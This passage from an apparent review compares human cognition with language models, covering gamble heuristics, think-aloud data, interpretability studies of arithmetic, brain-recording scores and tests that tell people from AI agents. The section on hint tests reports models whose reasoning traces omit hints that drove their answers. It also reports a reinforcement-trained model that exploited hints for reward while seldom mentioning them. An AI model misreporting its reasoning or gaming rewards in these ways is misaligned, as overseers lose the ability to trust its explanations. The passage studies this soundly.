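### The priority heuristic

Researchers can also record what people look at, which doesn't depend on what they are able to report. One theory that had to face such records was the priority heuristic, which Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed in 2006 as an account of how people choose between gambles. *Beyond the Surface* gives its rules for two gambles with gains:

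1. Compare the minimum outcomes. If they differ by more than 10% of the largest outcome, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum outcomes. If they differ by more than 10 percentage points, choose the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum.

Take two choices that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous:

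| Options | What most people choose |
|---|---|
| An 80% chance of £4,000, or £3,000 for certain | £3,000 for certain |
| A 20% chance of £4,000, or a 25% chance of £3,000 | A 20% chance of £4,000 |

In the top row, the minimum outcomes of £0 and £3,000 differ by far more than £400, so the heuristic picks the £3,000 without using any probabilities. In the bottom row, both minimums are £0 and their probabilities (80% and 75%) are too close to matter, so the heuristic picks the higher maximum. It gets both choices right without any trade-offs. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* explains that the heuristic is non-compensatory because it can decide without using every feature of a gamble.

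Prospect theory also predicts both choices, but by a very different process. It multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight that depends on its probability. With a standard set of weights, 80% counts as about 61%, 25% as 29% and 20% as 26%. If we use the amounts of money as the values, the top gamble is worth £2,440, less than the certain £3,000. In the bottom row, the 20% chance is worth £1,040 and the 25% chance £870. These choices therefore can't distinguish the two theories. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig tested the heuristic on a larger set of choices, and it predicted them at least as well as several theories based on weighing outcomes. People also took longer over problems that required more of the heuristic's steps.

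The theories differ more clearly in how they predict people will search for information. Mouselab, a computer program, hides each outcome and probability in a box that opens only when the participant moves the cursor over it, and records the order and duration of each look. Someone using the heuristic should move between gambles, from one minimum to the other, and stop as soon as a rule applies. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities should move within each gamble, from an outcome to its probability, and open every box.

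Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen (2008) used such records to argue against the heuristic in *Process models deserve process data*. People often moved between an outcome and its probability, as they would if they were combining the two. Opening boxes with a mouse might affect how people search, but eye movements, which take much less effort, showed a similar pattern. In *The Dynamics of Decision Making in Risky Choice*, people moved their eyes mostly within gambles and paid more attention to outcomes with higher probabilities.

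In their reply, the heuristic's inventors agreed that a process model needs process tests, but argued that people choose their strategy according to how hard the choice is. The heuristic's exact predictions are also hard to state. A person has to look at both outcomes to find the minimum, so she must read some of the boxes before she can apply the first rule. And looking at two numbers in succession doesn't prove that she multiplied them.

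The heuristic's inventors and Thorsten Pachur later tested it in more detail in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*. The direction of people's search fitted the heuristic better than it fitted a generic weighing model, but neither could explain how often people looked at each item. People seemed to make more trade-offs when choices were easy, but even then they may not have calculated anything. The paper cites a think-aloud study in which people who chose the gamble with the higher expected value had rarely calculated expected values. They more often made simple comparisons, such as noting that $900 is a lot more than $125.

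### Using spoken thoughts to find a model

The gamble studies compared existing psychological theories. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, used spoken thoughts to look for new ones. The data came from 72 people who thought aloud while making 19 choices between gambles. For each person, Llama 3.1 70B wrote process models as short programs, using the best one so far as a starting point for improvement. In one condition it was given only the person's choices, and in the other it was also given transcripts of their spoken thoughts.

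For 43 of the 72 people (59.7%), the transcripts led to a model that fitted ten held-out choices better, and the average improvement was statistically significant. Xie and colleagues also sorted the models into three main classes by the structure of their code. Some models calculated the overall value of each gamble before comparing them, some were based on the difference between the gambles, and some applied rules. For 50 people (69.4%), the best model with the transcripts belonged to a different class from the best model without them.

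Xie and colleagues conclude that spoken thoughts can identify mechanisms that choices alone cannot. The better fit gives this some support, although in both conditions the program also used the ten held-out choices to select its models. The change of class is much weaker evidence. If the three classes were equally common and the program assigned people to them at random, 67% would change class between any two runs. To find out how much of the observed 69.4% came from the transcripts, the researchers would need to run the same condition twice and count the changes.

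### Is a reasoning trace a think-aloud report?

A reasoning trace often reads like a transcript of someone thinking aloud, including a "wait" when a step goes wrong, but the two are produced differently. On Ericsson and Simon's account, speech is a by-product of thinking, in which a person solving a problem puts some of what she attends to into words. In a language model, the forward passes that write the trace also solve the problem, and the tokens may or may not reflect the network activity that mattered for solving it.

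A model's later steps also depend on the trace in a way that a person's don't usually depend on speech. If thinking aloud works as it should, a person would go through much the same steps in silence. But a model's later passes take the trace as input, so removing it can remove part of the computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat the trace as an "externalized computational state". On this view, the trace is more like the working someone writes down during long division than a commentary. A person can need that working to get the answer, even if it isn't a complete account of how they got it.

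Researchers can test whether a model uses its reasoning trace by editing the trace. Suppose a model calculates 17 × 6 by writing that 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42. If a researcher changes 42 to 48 and the model then answers 108, it used that line. If it still answers 102, it didn't need the line, or it noticed the mistake. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends this kind of test, and says a trace is weak evidence about the model's computation if editing the trace rarely changes the answer.

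Many steps in a trace probably have very little effect on the final answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the probability of the final answer after each step. Models often settled on an answer quite suddenly, well before the end of the trace, and the remaining steps left its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that the steps that matter are rare and can look just like the others, so a reader can't easily pick them out.

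The incentives also differ. A participant in a think-aloud study is asked to say what comes to mind, and it doesn't matter to her whether it sounds sensible. Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers, whether or not the trace explains them. The models are also trained on a vast number of worked solutions, which people tidy up before publishing. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) argues that if correct answers often come with invalid reasoning, researchers can't assume that a trace shows the model's reasoning. According to work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, the trace is more trustworthy when the model can't solve the problem without it.

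### Testing traces with hints

The most common test of faithfulness resembles the stockings experiment. Researchers add a cue to a question that they expect to influence the answer, check whether it did, and see whether the trace mentions it. In 2023, before there were reasoning models, Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer could influence models without their explanations mentioning it. That year, Lanham and colleagues shortened traces or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks.

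Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the main early test of reasoning models, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises their results. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In a separate experiment, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

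Young ran a larger version with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all of which pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured this answer, and another was that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether its trace acknowledged the hint. Claude classified 69.7% of these traces as doing so, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

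These percentages depend heavily on the definition of acknowledgement. Young also used a classifier that first searched for key phrases and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three other models. It put the overall figure at 82.6%, and the difference was much larger for some hints:

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the classifier |
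|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer the grading system expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude had to decide whether the trace relied on the hint, while the classifier accepted any mention of a professor's view. A trace that mentioned the professor but argued for her answer on other grounds could pass the classifier's test and fail Claude's. DeepSeek-R1's score of 74.8% is almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition and possible changes to the model.

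A model may also switch answers by chance, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. The sixth hint only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to it 186 times in 5,976 runs. If those switches were all due to chance, a similar number of the 650 switches in the top row of the table, about 29%, could be too. In those cases the hint had no effect, so a trace that left it out wouldn't be unfaithful.

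*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the answer, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a trace may be incomplete because the model had a limited budget for writing it. Duncker's remark about protocols also applies here. Suppose a hint makes a model look for arguments for answer C, and the model bases its answer on one it finds. The trace would then give the argument that produced the answer but not the reason the model looked for it, much like a shopper who says that the stockings felt nice.

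*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a way to separate these cases by checking whether the prompt affects the answer through the trace or bypasses it. For example, a researcher could keep the trace the model wrote with the hint, remove the hint from the question, and have the model answer again. If the model still chooses C, the trace is enough to produce that answer. If it goes back to its original answer, the hint was influencing it in some way other than through the trace.

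So a missing hint shows that the trace left out a cause, but it doesn't show that the rest of the trace is made up. People leave out causes too, but this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because almost any system that reports only part of its processing would do the same. A model's explanation after the fact, for example of how it added two numbers, is more like the shoppers' answers than a trace is. In Young's experiment, a simple keyword search found the hints in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final responses. Young calls this suppression, but final responses are often short and may leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

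### Comparing what people and models write

If traces are at least partial records of a process, researchers can compare their content with what people say when they think aloud. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), Kargupta, Li and colleagues listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as working backwards from a goal, checking a step or judging one's own knowledge. They used GPT-4.1 to look for these elements in 192,709 traces from what they count as 18 models. They also collected 54 think-aloud records from 18 people.

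One problem was the classic puzzle of whether dominoes can cover an 8 × 8 chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. They can't, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one black and one white square. A person explained this in 166 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632, and at one point listed the squares on the diagonal as alternating in colour, although they are all the same. It correctly concluded that the task was impossible, but its explanation was wrong, because it stated that the remaining black and white squares were equal in number and that the obstacle was something else. On an open-ended question about healthcare policy, the person's record was longer, at 2,071 tokens to R1's 747.

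The direct comparison between people and models used only 30 human-annotated traces. People showed self-awareness in 49% of cases and models in 19%. For abstraction, the figures were 54% and 36%. Even with 30 traces from each group, the margin of error on the difference in abstraction would be about 25 percentage points, so the 18-point gap could easily be due to chance. The gap in self-awareness is harder to attribute to chance, although it is one of the largest gaps among 28 comparisons.

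Kargupta and colleagues describe the human records as qualitative reference points, not a benchmark. They also suggest models may score higher on some elements because models write out steps that people leave unsaid. The conditions also differed, since the people could search the web and take notes, and had to say what they were doing.

Because human records are scarce, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, used the introductions of published papers as a stand-in for their authors' thinking. They asked models to reason about a new topic as a particular researcher would, and had GPT-5 nano rate the results on a five-point scale. Giving Llama 3.1 the researcher's earlier work raised its scores for matching that person's way of thinking by at most 0.12 points. It isn't clear what a higher score would mean, because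 researchers write introductions to persuade readers, often long after they have solved the problem.

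## Looking inside the model

Spoken thoughts and reasoning traces leave out much of the processing behind an answer. A researcher with a language model's weights doesn't need to rely on them. She can record every activation (the numbers inside the network) during a run, change any of them, and run the same case again with everything else held fixed. A psychologist can't do this with a person, who remembers the question the second time and whose neurons are mostly inaccessible. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the difficulty is therefore in interpreting a network's activations rather than observing them. Even a fairly small language model produces hundreds of thousands of numbers for each token, and the challenge is to find a description of them simple enough to compare with a theory of thinking.

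Evidence from inside a model comes in three grades. Researchers may be able to decode a quantity, which means recovering it from the model's activations with a formula. They may find that the activations predict recordings from people's brains. Or they may change an internal variable and find that the answer changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. Only this last result shows that the model uses the variable to produce its answer.

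### Decoding a quantity and changing it

Researchers decode a quantity by training a probe, usually a simple linear formula, to predict it from the activations. The study of gpt-oss-20b in the four-button task used such a probe to recover the chosen button. But a network can contain information that it never uses. Suppose a network adds three digits and also keeps a copy of the last digit in a neuron with no outgoing connections. A probe would recover that digit perfectly, but changing the neuron would not affect the answer.

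An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network adds x, y and z by first calculating s = x + y and then s + z, and that it holds s at some location L. The researcher takes these steps:

1. Run the network on a source input, such as 4, 5, 9, and save the activity at L.
2. Run it on a base input, such as 1, 2, 3, which normally gives 6, but replace the activity at L with the saved activity.
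3. Make the same swap in the proposed algorithm. Now s is 4 + 5 = 9, so the answer should be 9 + 3 = 12.

The network passes if it also outputs 12. In general, if C is the algorithm, N the network, a the base and b the source, the hypothesis requires that

N(a, with L taken from b) = C(a, with s taken from b)

for every pair of inputs. One successful swap is weak evidence. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with 4, 5, 6 as the source, but a network that started with y + z could then give the same answer:

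| What location L holds | Output with source 4, 5, 6 | Output with source 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. For larger problems, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If a variable is spread across many neurons, researchers can translate the activity into new coordinates, make the swap there and translate back, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains. They have to search for suitable coordinates, so a fair test uses pairs of inputs that were not used in the search.

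Decoding and intervention can suggest different algorithms. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the internal sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Its representations of the months form a circle, like the numbers on a clock face, which on its own might suggest that the model counts six places round the circle.

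They also copied activity in the other direction, from month questions into unrelated addition problems. When they copied the sum from "six months after August", the model tended to answer 14 (or sometimes 114, for unclear reasons). Across all the month questions, the swap gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but the model gave different numbers for them after the swap, so the copied activity must have encoded more than a position on a circle of twelve months.

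### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers when it answers at once. They trained a second network to break Haiku's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then worked out which features influenced which others. For 36 + 59, they found what Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, call a dual pathway:

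- One path estimates the size of the sum. It combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and arrives at a sum near 92.
- The other path fixes the last digit. It has a memorised entry for 6 + 9, which says that the sum ends in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate can be wrong by almost 5 without affecting the answer, but an estimate of 89 would give 85.

To test this account, the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6. Haiku confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they instead suppressed the features for the 9, Haiku answered 91. That answer's last digit doesn't match that of 6 + 6, which is 2, so the account is incomplete. The second network also only approximates Haiku's activity, with an average error of about 22%.

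Haiku also uses the feature for 6 + 9 outside explicit sums, such as when it predicts that volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as we would expect if Haiku uses the feature to add.

Haiku's explanation of how it got 95 was that it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the features behind its answer showed the two parallel paths, not this procedure. Haiku probably learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method. It probably learned to do addition separately, because adding correctly helped it predict text. Like the shoppers who praised the stockings, it gave a plausible account of how someone might have reached the answer.

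### Other models and other descriptions

Researchers who study other models find similar components but describe them differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in Llama 3 8B as a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180 and makes those answers more likely. It responds to 226 − 68, as do other neurons that favour 158 for different reasons. Keeping only 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, about 1.5% of the total, preserved most of the model's arithmetic performance.

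In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that GPT-J uses a more unified method. It represents each number by its position on several dials and by its size along a line. On a dial with ten positions, 36 is six tenths of a turn and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, ending at 5. On a dial with a hundred positions, they make 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, ending at 95. To test this, they replaced GPT-J's activity for the first number with their mathematical description of it. The description had about 86% of the original activity's effect on the answer.

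Baeumel and colleagues instead propose that separate groups of neurons handle each digit. In one of their interchange interventions, the base was 347 + 231 = 578 and the source was 261 + 512 = 773. Replacing only the activations of the units-digit neurons in the base with those from the source changed the answer to 573, as predicted. Over many sums in Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the predicted answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were lower for the 70-billion-parameter version, at 15% to 33.5%, so the proposed groups of neurons explain only part of how the models add.

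To some extent, these are different descriptions of the same thing. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 could be one of Nikankin's heuristics, a reading from a ten-position dial, or part of Baeumel's units group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of their digit groups. But the descriptions differ on how many neurons matter. One of the digit groups includes about 60% of the relevant neurons in an average layer. In the months study, by contrast, removing 28 neurons from a single layer cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

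None of these studies found that a large language model adds in columns from right to left within a single pass. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in units digits that should have produced a carry, the units digit usually changed without the tens digit going up by one, so the model must handle carrying elsewhere. The network's design doesn't rule out explicit carrying, since *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found a carry inside a small model trained only on multiplication. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that networks trained from scratch to add can learn different methods when the answer is a single token, depending partly on chance and the training algorithm.

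Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba, writes long answers one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to its right. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units to 11, so the amount flowing into the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The carry is the whole part, 1. If the estimate is noisy, mistakes should be most common when the true amount is close to a whole number, and they were. A person who adds columns from the right would have no reason to make more mistakes at 1.99 than at 1.51.

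That match between theory and errors is good evidence, but the study's internal evidence comes mostly from decoding. Probes could often recover the correct digit when Qwen wrote the wrong one. Wen and colleagues used the decoded quantities to correct some of Qwen's answers, which shows that the information was present but not that Qwen uses it in that form. In a related result from *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), improving the way a small Llama model represented the last digits of numbers did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on longer sums.

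Interventions can be ambiguous too. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, 2026) found that Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for bare sums, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the formats share a mechanism. But the answer can already be decoded at the layers they studied, so the copied activity may simply have supplied it.

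People also do arithmetic in different ways. To work out 36 + 59, one person might add in columns and carry the 1, another might add 30 + 50 and 6 + 9 and then combine 80 and 15, and a third might calculate 36 + 60 − 1. Most adults have memorised 6 + 9, as Haiku has, and many make rough estimates to check a bill. The format of a sum may also affect the method, which could explain why carrying clearly slowed people down only when the sums were in digits.

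A model's method can also depend on whether it writes out its steps. If it writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then uses that line, the whole calculation may follow the school method even if each pass works like Haiku's. So the findings about single passes don't show how a reasoning model adds when it writes out its steps.

### Similarity to brain recordings

Researchers can use brain recordings to compare a model's internal activity with a person's. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*. People read or hear some text in a scanner, and the model processes the same text. Researchers use part of the text to fit a linear formula that predicts the response at each point in the brain from the model's activations. They then use the formula to predict people's responses to the rest of the text. The brain score is the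 correlation between those predictions and the actual responses.

In studies of language, the brain recordings often come from the language network, a set of regions in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Its exact location varies from person to person, so researchers find it in each participant with a separate task. Many studies score every layer of the model and report only the best, as *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) does. As with surprisal, this favours deeper models. Shah and colleagues warn that the choice of layer and the choice of similarity measure can each change the result.

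Brain scans are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The highest correlation it could reach is the noise ceiling. If the part of the response that the text causes has variance S, the noise in one scan has variance N, and researchers average n scans, then

noise ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n))

If the noise variance is four times the signal variance and each person reads every sentence four times, the ceiling is √(1/2), or 0.71. A model with a correlation of 0.60 reaches 85% of that ceiling.

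The ceiling is easy to get wrong. In this example, two separate averages of four scans would correlate at only 0.5, because both contain noise. Maier and colleagues cite work showing that researchers often mistake this kind of reliability for the highest correlation a model could achieve. Dividing by 0.5 instead of 0.71 would give the model an impossible 120%. Maier and colleagues also found that the common methods make models seem closer to perfect than they are by underestimating the ceiling in various settings, for example when the response to the same text differs between scans or between people.

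When nobody sees the same item twice, as in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025), researchers have to estimate the ceiling from the agreement between participants. A model that reaches such a ceiling may predict someone's brain activity about as well as other people's brains do, but it could still use different information to do so.

Very different models can get similar brain scores, largely because the linear formula is flexible. Suppose a brain region responds more strongly to rare words. Any model whose activations carry information about how rare a word is can predict this response, whatever the model uses that information for. The formula also gives the same score to a model and a rotated copy in which every unit is a mixture of the original units, because it can undo the rotation. This is Anderson's mimicry argument again, with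 the rotation as the code that translates one representation into another.

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) removed this flexibility by predicting each point in the language network from the single unit that matched it best. Across 12 models, a random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The drop appeared in every model, so the individual units have something in common with the brain recordings. But the correlations were tiny even before the rotation, and most of the match remained after it.

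Similarity may also come from the text itself. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models with brain recordings in English, Chinese and French, and found that how closely they matched depended on the models' training data, not on the languages' structure. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models with each other on 800 reasoning problems. Their internal activity was most alike on problems where their reasoning failed, which suggests that the similarity came more from the shared input than from shared reasoning.

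Researchers can also change a model's brain score and measure the effect on its language ability. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that a model altered to predict brain activity less well became worse at language, while one tuned to predict it better improved. This supports the claim that brain-related information matters for language ability more strongly than a correlation would. But a model that lost basic information about words and grammar would get worse at both language and predicting brain activity, whether or not it had used that information as people do.

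### The human side of the comparison

An interchange intervention needs a proposed algorithm, and Geiger and colleagues note that linguistics and cognitive science can supply one. They tested a theory of how to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model that got 88% of the problems right partly followed the theory's steps, while a simpler network that got 46% right did not. This kind of result connects the model to the theory, but the same test can't be used to find out whether people follow those steps. Doctors can stimulate part of a person's brain and disrupt a calculation, but they can't take the partial sum from one person's calculation and put it into another's. Each point in a brain scan also averages over a huge number of neurons. The human algorithm therefore usually remains a theory that researchers infer from response times, errors, spoken reports and scans.

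This makes it easier to show that a model differs from people than that it matches them. The interventions on Haiku are good evidence that it doesn't carry from right to left in a single pass, so it differs from anyone who does. To show that it matches some other group, psychologists would need evidence that these people estimate the size of the sum and look up its last digit separately. Some errors might help. If someone says that 36 + 59 is 105, they may have estimated too high, and a forgotten carry couldn't explain the answer. An answer of 85 would be less informative, because either a low estimate or a forgotten carry could produce it.

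## Testing error patterns and process signatures across many tasks

Behaviour is still the main thing that researchers can measure in the same way in people and models. A match on one task could easily be a coincidence. Coincidence is less likely if, across many different tasks, the model also makes the same mistakes as people, reacts to the same changes in the task and acts in a similar order.

### Errors, conditions and sequences

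Suppose a person and a model each get 70% of questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 49% of the questions and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Error consistency measures how far their agreement exceeds this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If they agree on 79% of the questions, their error consistency is 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5. A value of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

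Shared difficulty can produce much of this agreement. Suppose half of the questions are so easy that a model and a person always get them right, and each independently gets 40% of the others right. Both would still score 70%, but they would agree on 76% of the questions, for an error consistency of 0.43. Comparing the wrong answers themselves helps, since a hard question usually has several.

Researchers can also compare how changing a task affects people and models. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, and they make more mistakes when the word "red" appears in blue. A model might also make more mistakes, but with an increase seven times as large, so the size of the effect matters as well as its direction.

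The order of actions can distinguish players who get the same result. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly choose from four decks of cards, A to D, that differ in risk and reward. Suppose one player chooses CCCCCDDDDD and another chooses CDCDCDCDCD. Both players win the same amount if the cards in each deck are in a fixed order. But the first player repeats the previous choice eight times out of nine, and the second never does.

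### Thirty short tasks

Rmus and colleagues designed their 30 tasks to take less than a minute each. They collected 50 runs of the whole battery from each of the three agents to compare with the 97 people. On each turn, an agent received a screenshot and replied with an action, such as which tile to click, and software carried it out. For each task, the researchers chose process features from earlier research, such as how often a player switches after a loss or swaps two items when recalling a list.

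They then trained a separate classifier for each task to tell people from agents. They report each classifier's success as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen person as more likely to be human than a randomly chosen agent run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Tasks | AUC from scores alone | AUC from process features |
|---|---|---|
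| 13 with no significant difference in scores | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 others | 0.80 | 0.87 |

On the first 13 tasks, the classifier usually distinguished people from agents using their process features, but did little better than chance using their scores. This contrast is partly a result of how the tasks were grouped, because these are the ones on which scores did not clearly differ. The classifier also had several process features but only one score. The other 17 tasks are a fairer test of how much the process features add, and the gain there is much smaller.

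Some of the "process" features also resemble ordinary scores. For the Stroop task, they include accuracy with and without a conflict between word and colour. These features can reveal a different pattern of errors, but they don't directly show the steps that led to it.

The researchers trained the classifier on some runs of the three agents and tested it on other runs of the same agents. The AUC of 0.88 therefore shows that these three agents had recognisable habits, but it doesn't show that future models will. Three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, a company that presumably has a commercial interest in telling people from machines. An independent replication would therefore be useful, although the researchers also tried hard to defeat their own test.

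### Training models to imitate the signatures

To do so, they trained five open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on three tasks that are easy to put into text: the Iowa Gambling Task; the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the sorting rule changes without warning; and the Information Sampling Task, in which players turn over numbered tiles in two rows of five and decide which row has the higher average.

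One version of each model learned only to predict people's actions. Another version also had to match people's average on each process feature. For feature k, its training added the penalty

w_k × ((f_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

where f_k is the model's value, μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation among people, and w_k is a weight. Suppose people repeat their last choice 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With a weight of 1, a model that does so 80% of the time gets a penalty of 4, and one that does so 50% of the time gets 0.25.

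The researchers measured each model's distance from people as the average difference in features, in standard deviations. The three agents were between 1.07 and 1.65 from people. The average distance was 0.40 for models trained to imitate actions and 0.22 for those also trained on the features. The models trained on the features were also closer to people on a second measure, which accounts for the spread of the values as well as their average.

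The researchers also trained a new classifier on the three tasks and counted how many runs it classed as human. They then repeated the test with features they had left out of the training, and with tasks on which the model had not trained:

| What the classifier judged | Trained on actions | Trained on features too | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used in training | 42% | 66% | 44% |
| Other features of the same task | 34% | 39% | 43% |
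| Features of a different task | 17% | 20% | Not applicable |

A model can therefore learn to imitate a signature once its developers have identified it. The penalty depends only on the signature's value, however the model produces it. In the example above, a program that ignored the cards and repeated its last choice at random 40% of the time would match people's average for repetition. If the training had given the models the process behind people's choices, features of the same task that were left out of the training should have become humanlike too. They did to some extent, but on them the models lost most of their advantage over models trained only to imitate actions. These features were probably not much harder to match, since Centaur's result hardly changed.

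The drop on other tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rmus and colleagues found that features from different tasks were mostly weakly correlated. How someone chooses between decks of cards may therefore reveal little about how they look for a sorting rule, and a model could learn one human process without learning the other.

The classifier is also an imperfect measure of likeness. It classed 90.5% of runs by the largest feature-trained model as human, compared with 44% for Centaur, although the two models were almost equally distant from people (0.40 and 0.44). It was trained to separate people from eight models, so it could class a ninth model as human just because that model differed from the other eight.

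### Centaur's close match

Centaur was closer to people on average than any of the three agents. But the average hides large differences between the tasks:

| Distance from people | Information sampling | Iowa | Wisconsin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.56 | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.15 | 3.32 | 0.48 | 1.65 |

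Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on the Iowa task and on the Columbia card task, in which players decide whether to keep sampling or stop, much as in information sampling. Centaur was least humanlike on the Wisconsin test, which was new to it. Claude, which had no special training on human choices, came closer to people on that test than Centaur did. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if Centaur had learned how people behave in particular kinds of experiment.

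*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) supports the same conclusion with smaller models trained on the same data. In familiar experiments, eight of these models predicted new people's choices about equally well, scoring from 0.51 to 0.54 (lower is better). In 18 new experiments, the scores ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and larger models did clearly better.

Centaur's 0.15 on information sampling can be consistent with its near-chance performance in the four-button task, because the two tests measure different things. The features for information sampling mostly describe how many tiles a player turns over, and a model could turn over a humanlike number of tiles without using what they showed. In the four-button task, Centaur had to name the right button at the end.

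### The right effects with different errors

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 54 open models with published human data on 13 kinds of psychology experiment. In one of these, the 2-back task, participants see a series of letters and respond when the current letter matches the one two places back. In the series G, V, V, the last V is a lure, because it matches the letter one place back instead of two. People and models both responded to lures more often than to ordinary non-matching letters, so a researcher who checked only for this effect would have called the models humanlike. But the models responded to 33% of the ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people.

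The Stroop task gave a similar result. Conflict between the word and the colour lowered people's accuracy from 98% to 93%, and the models' from 93% to 56%. When there was a conflict, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, and people 4%. (The models read a label giving the colour, since they couldn't see any ink.)

Larger models were not consistently closer to people. The last column gives the average for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters:

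| Measure | People | All 54 models | Nine largest |
|---|---|---|---|
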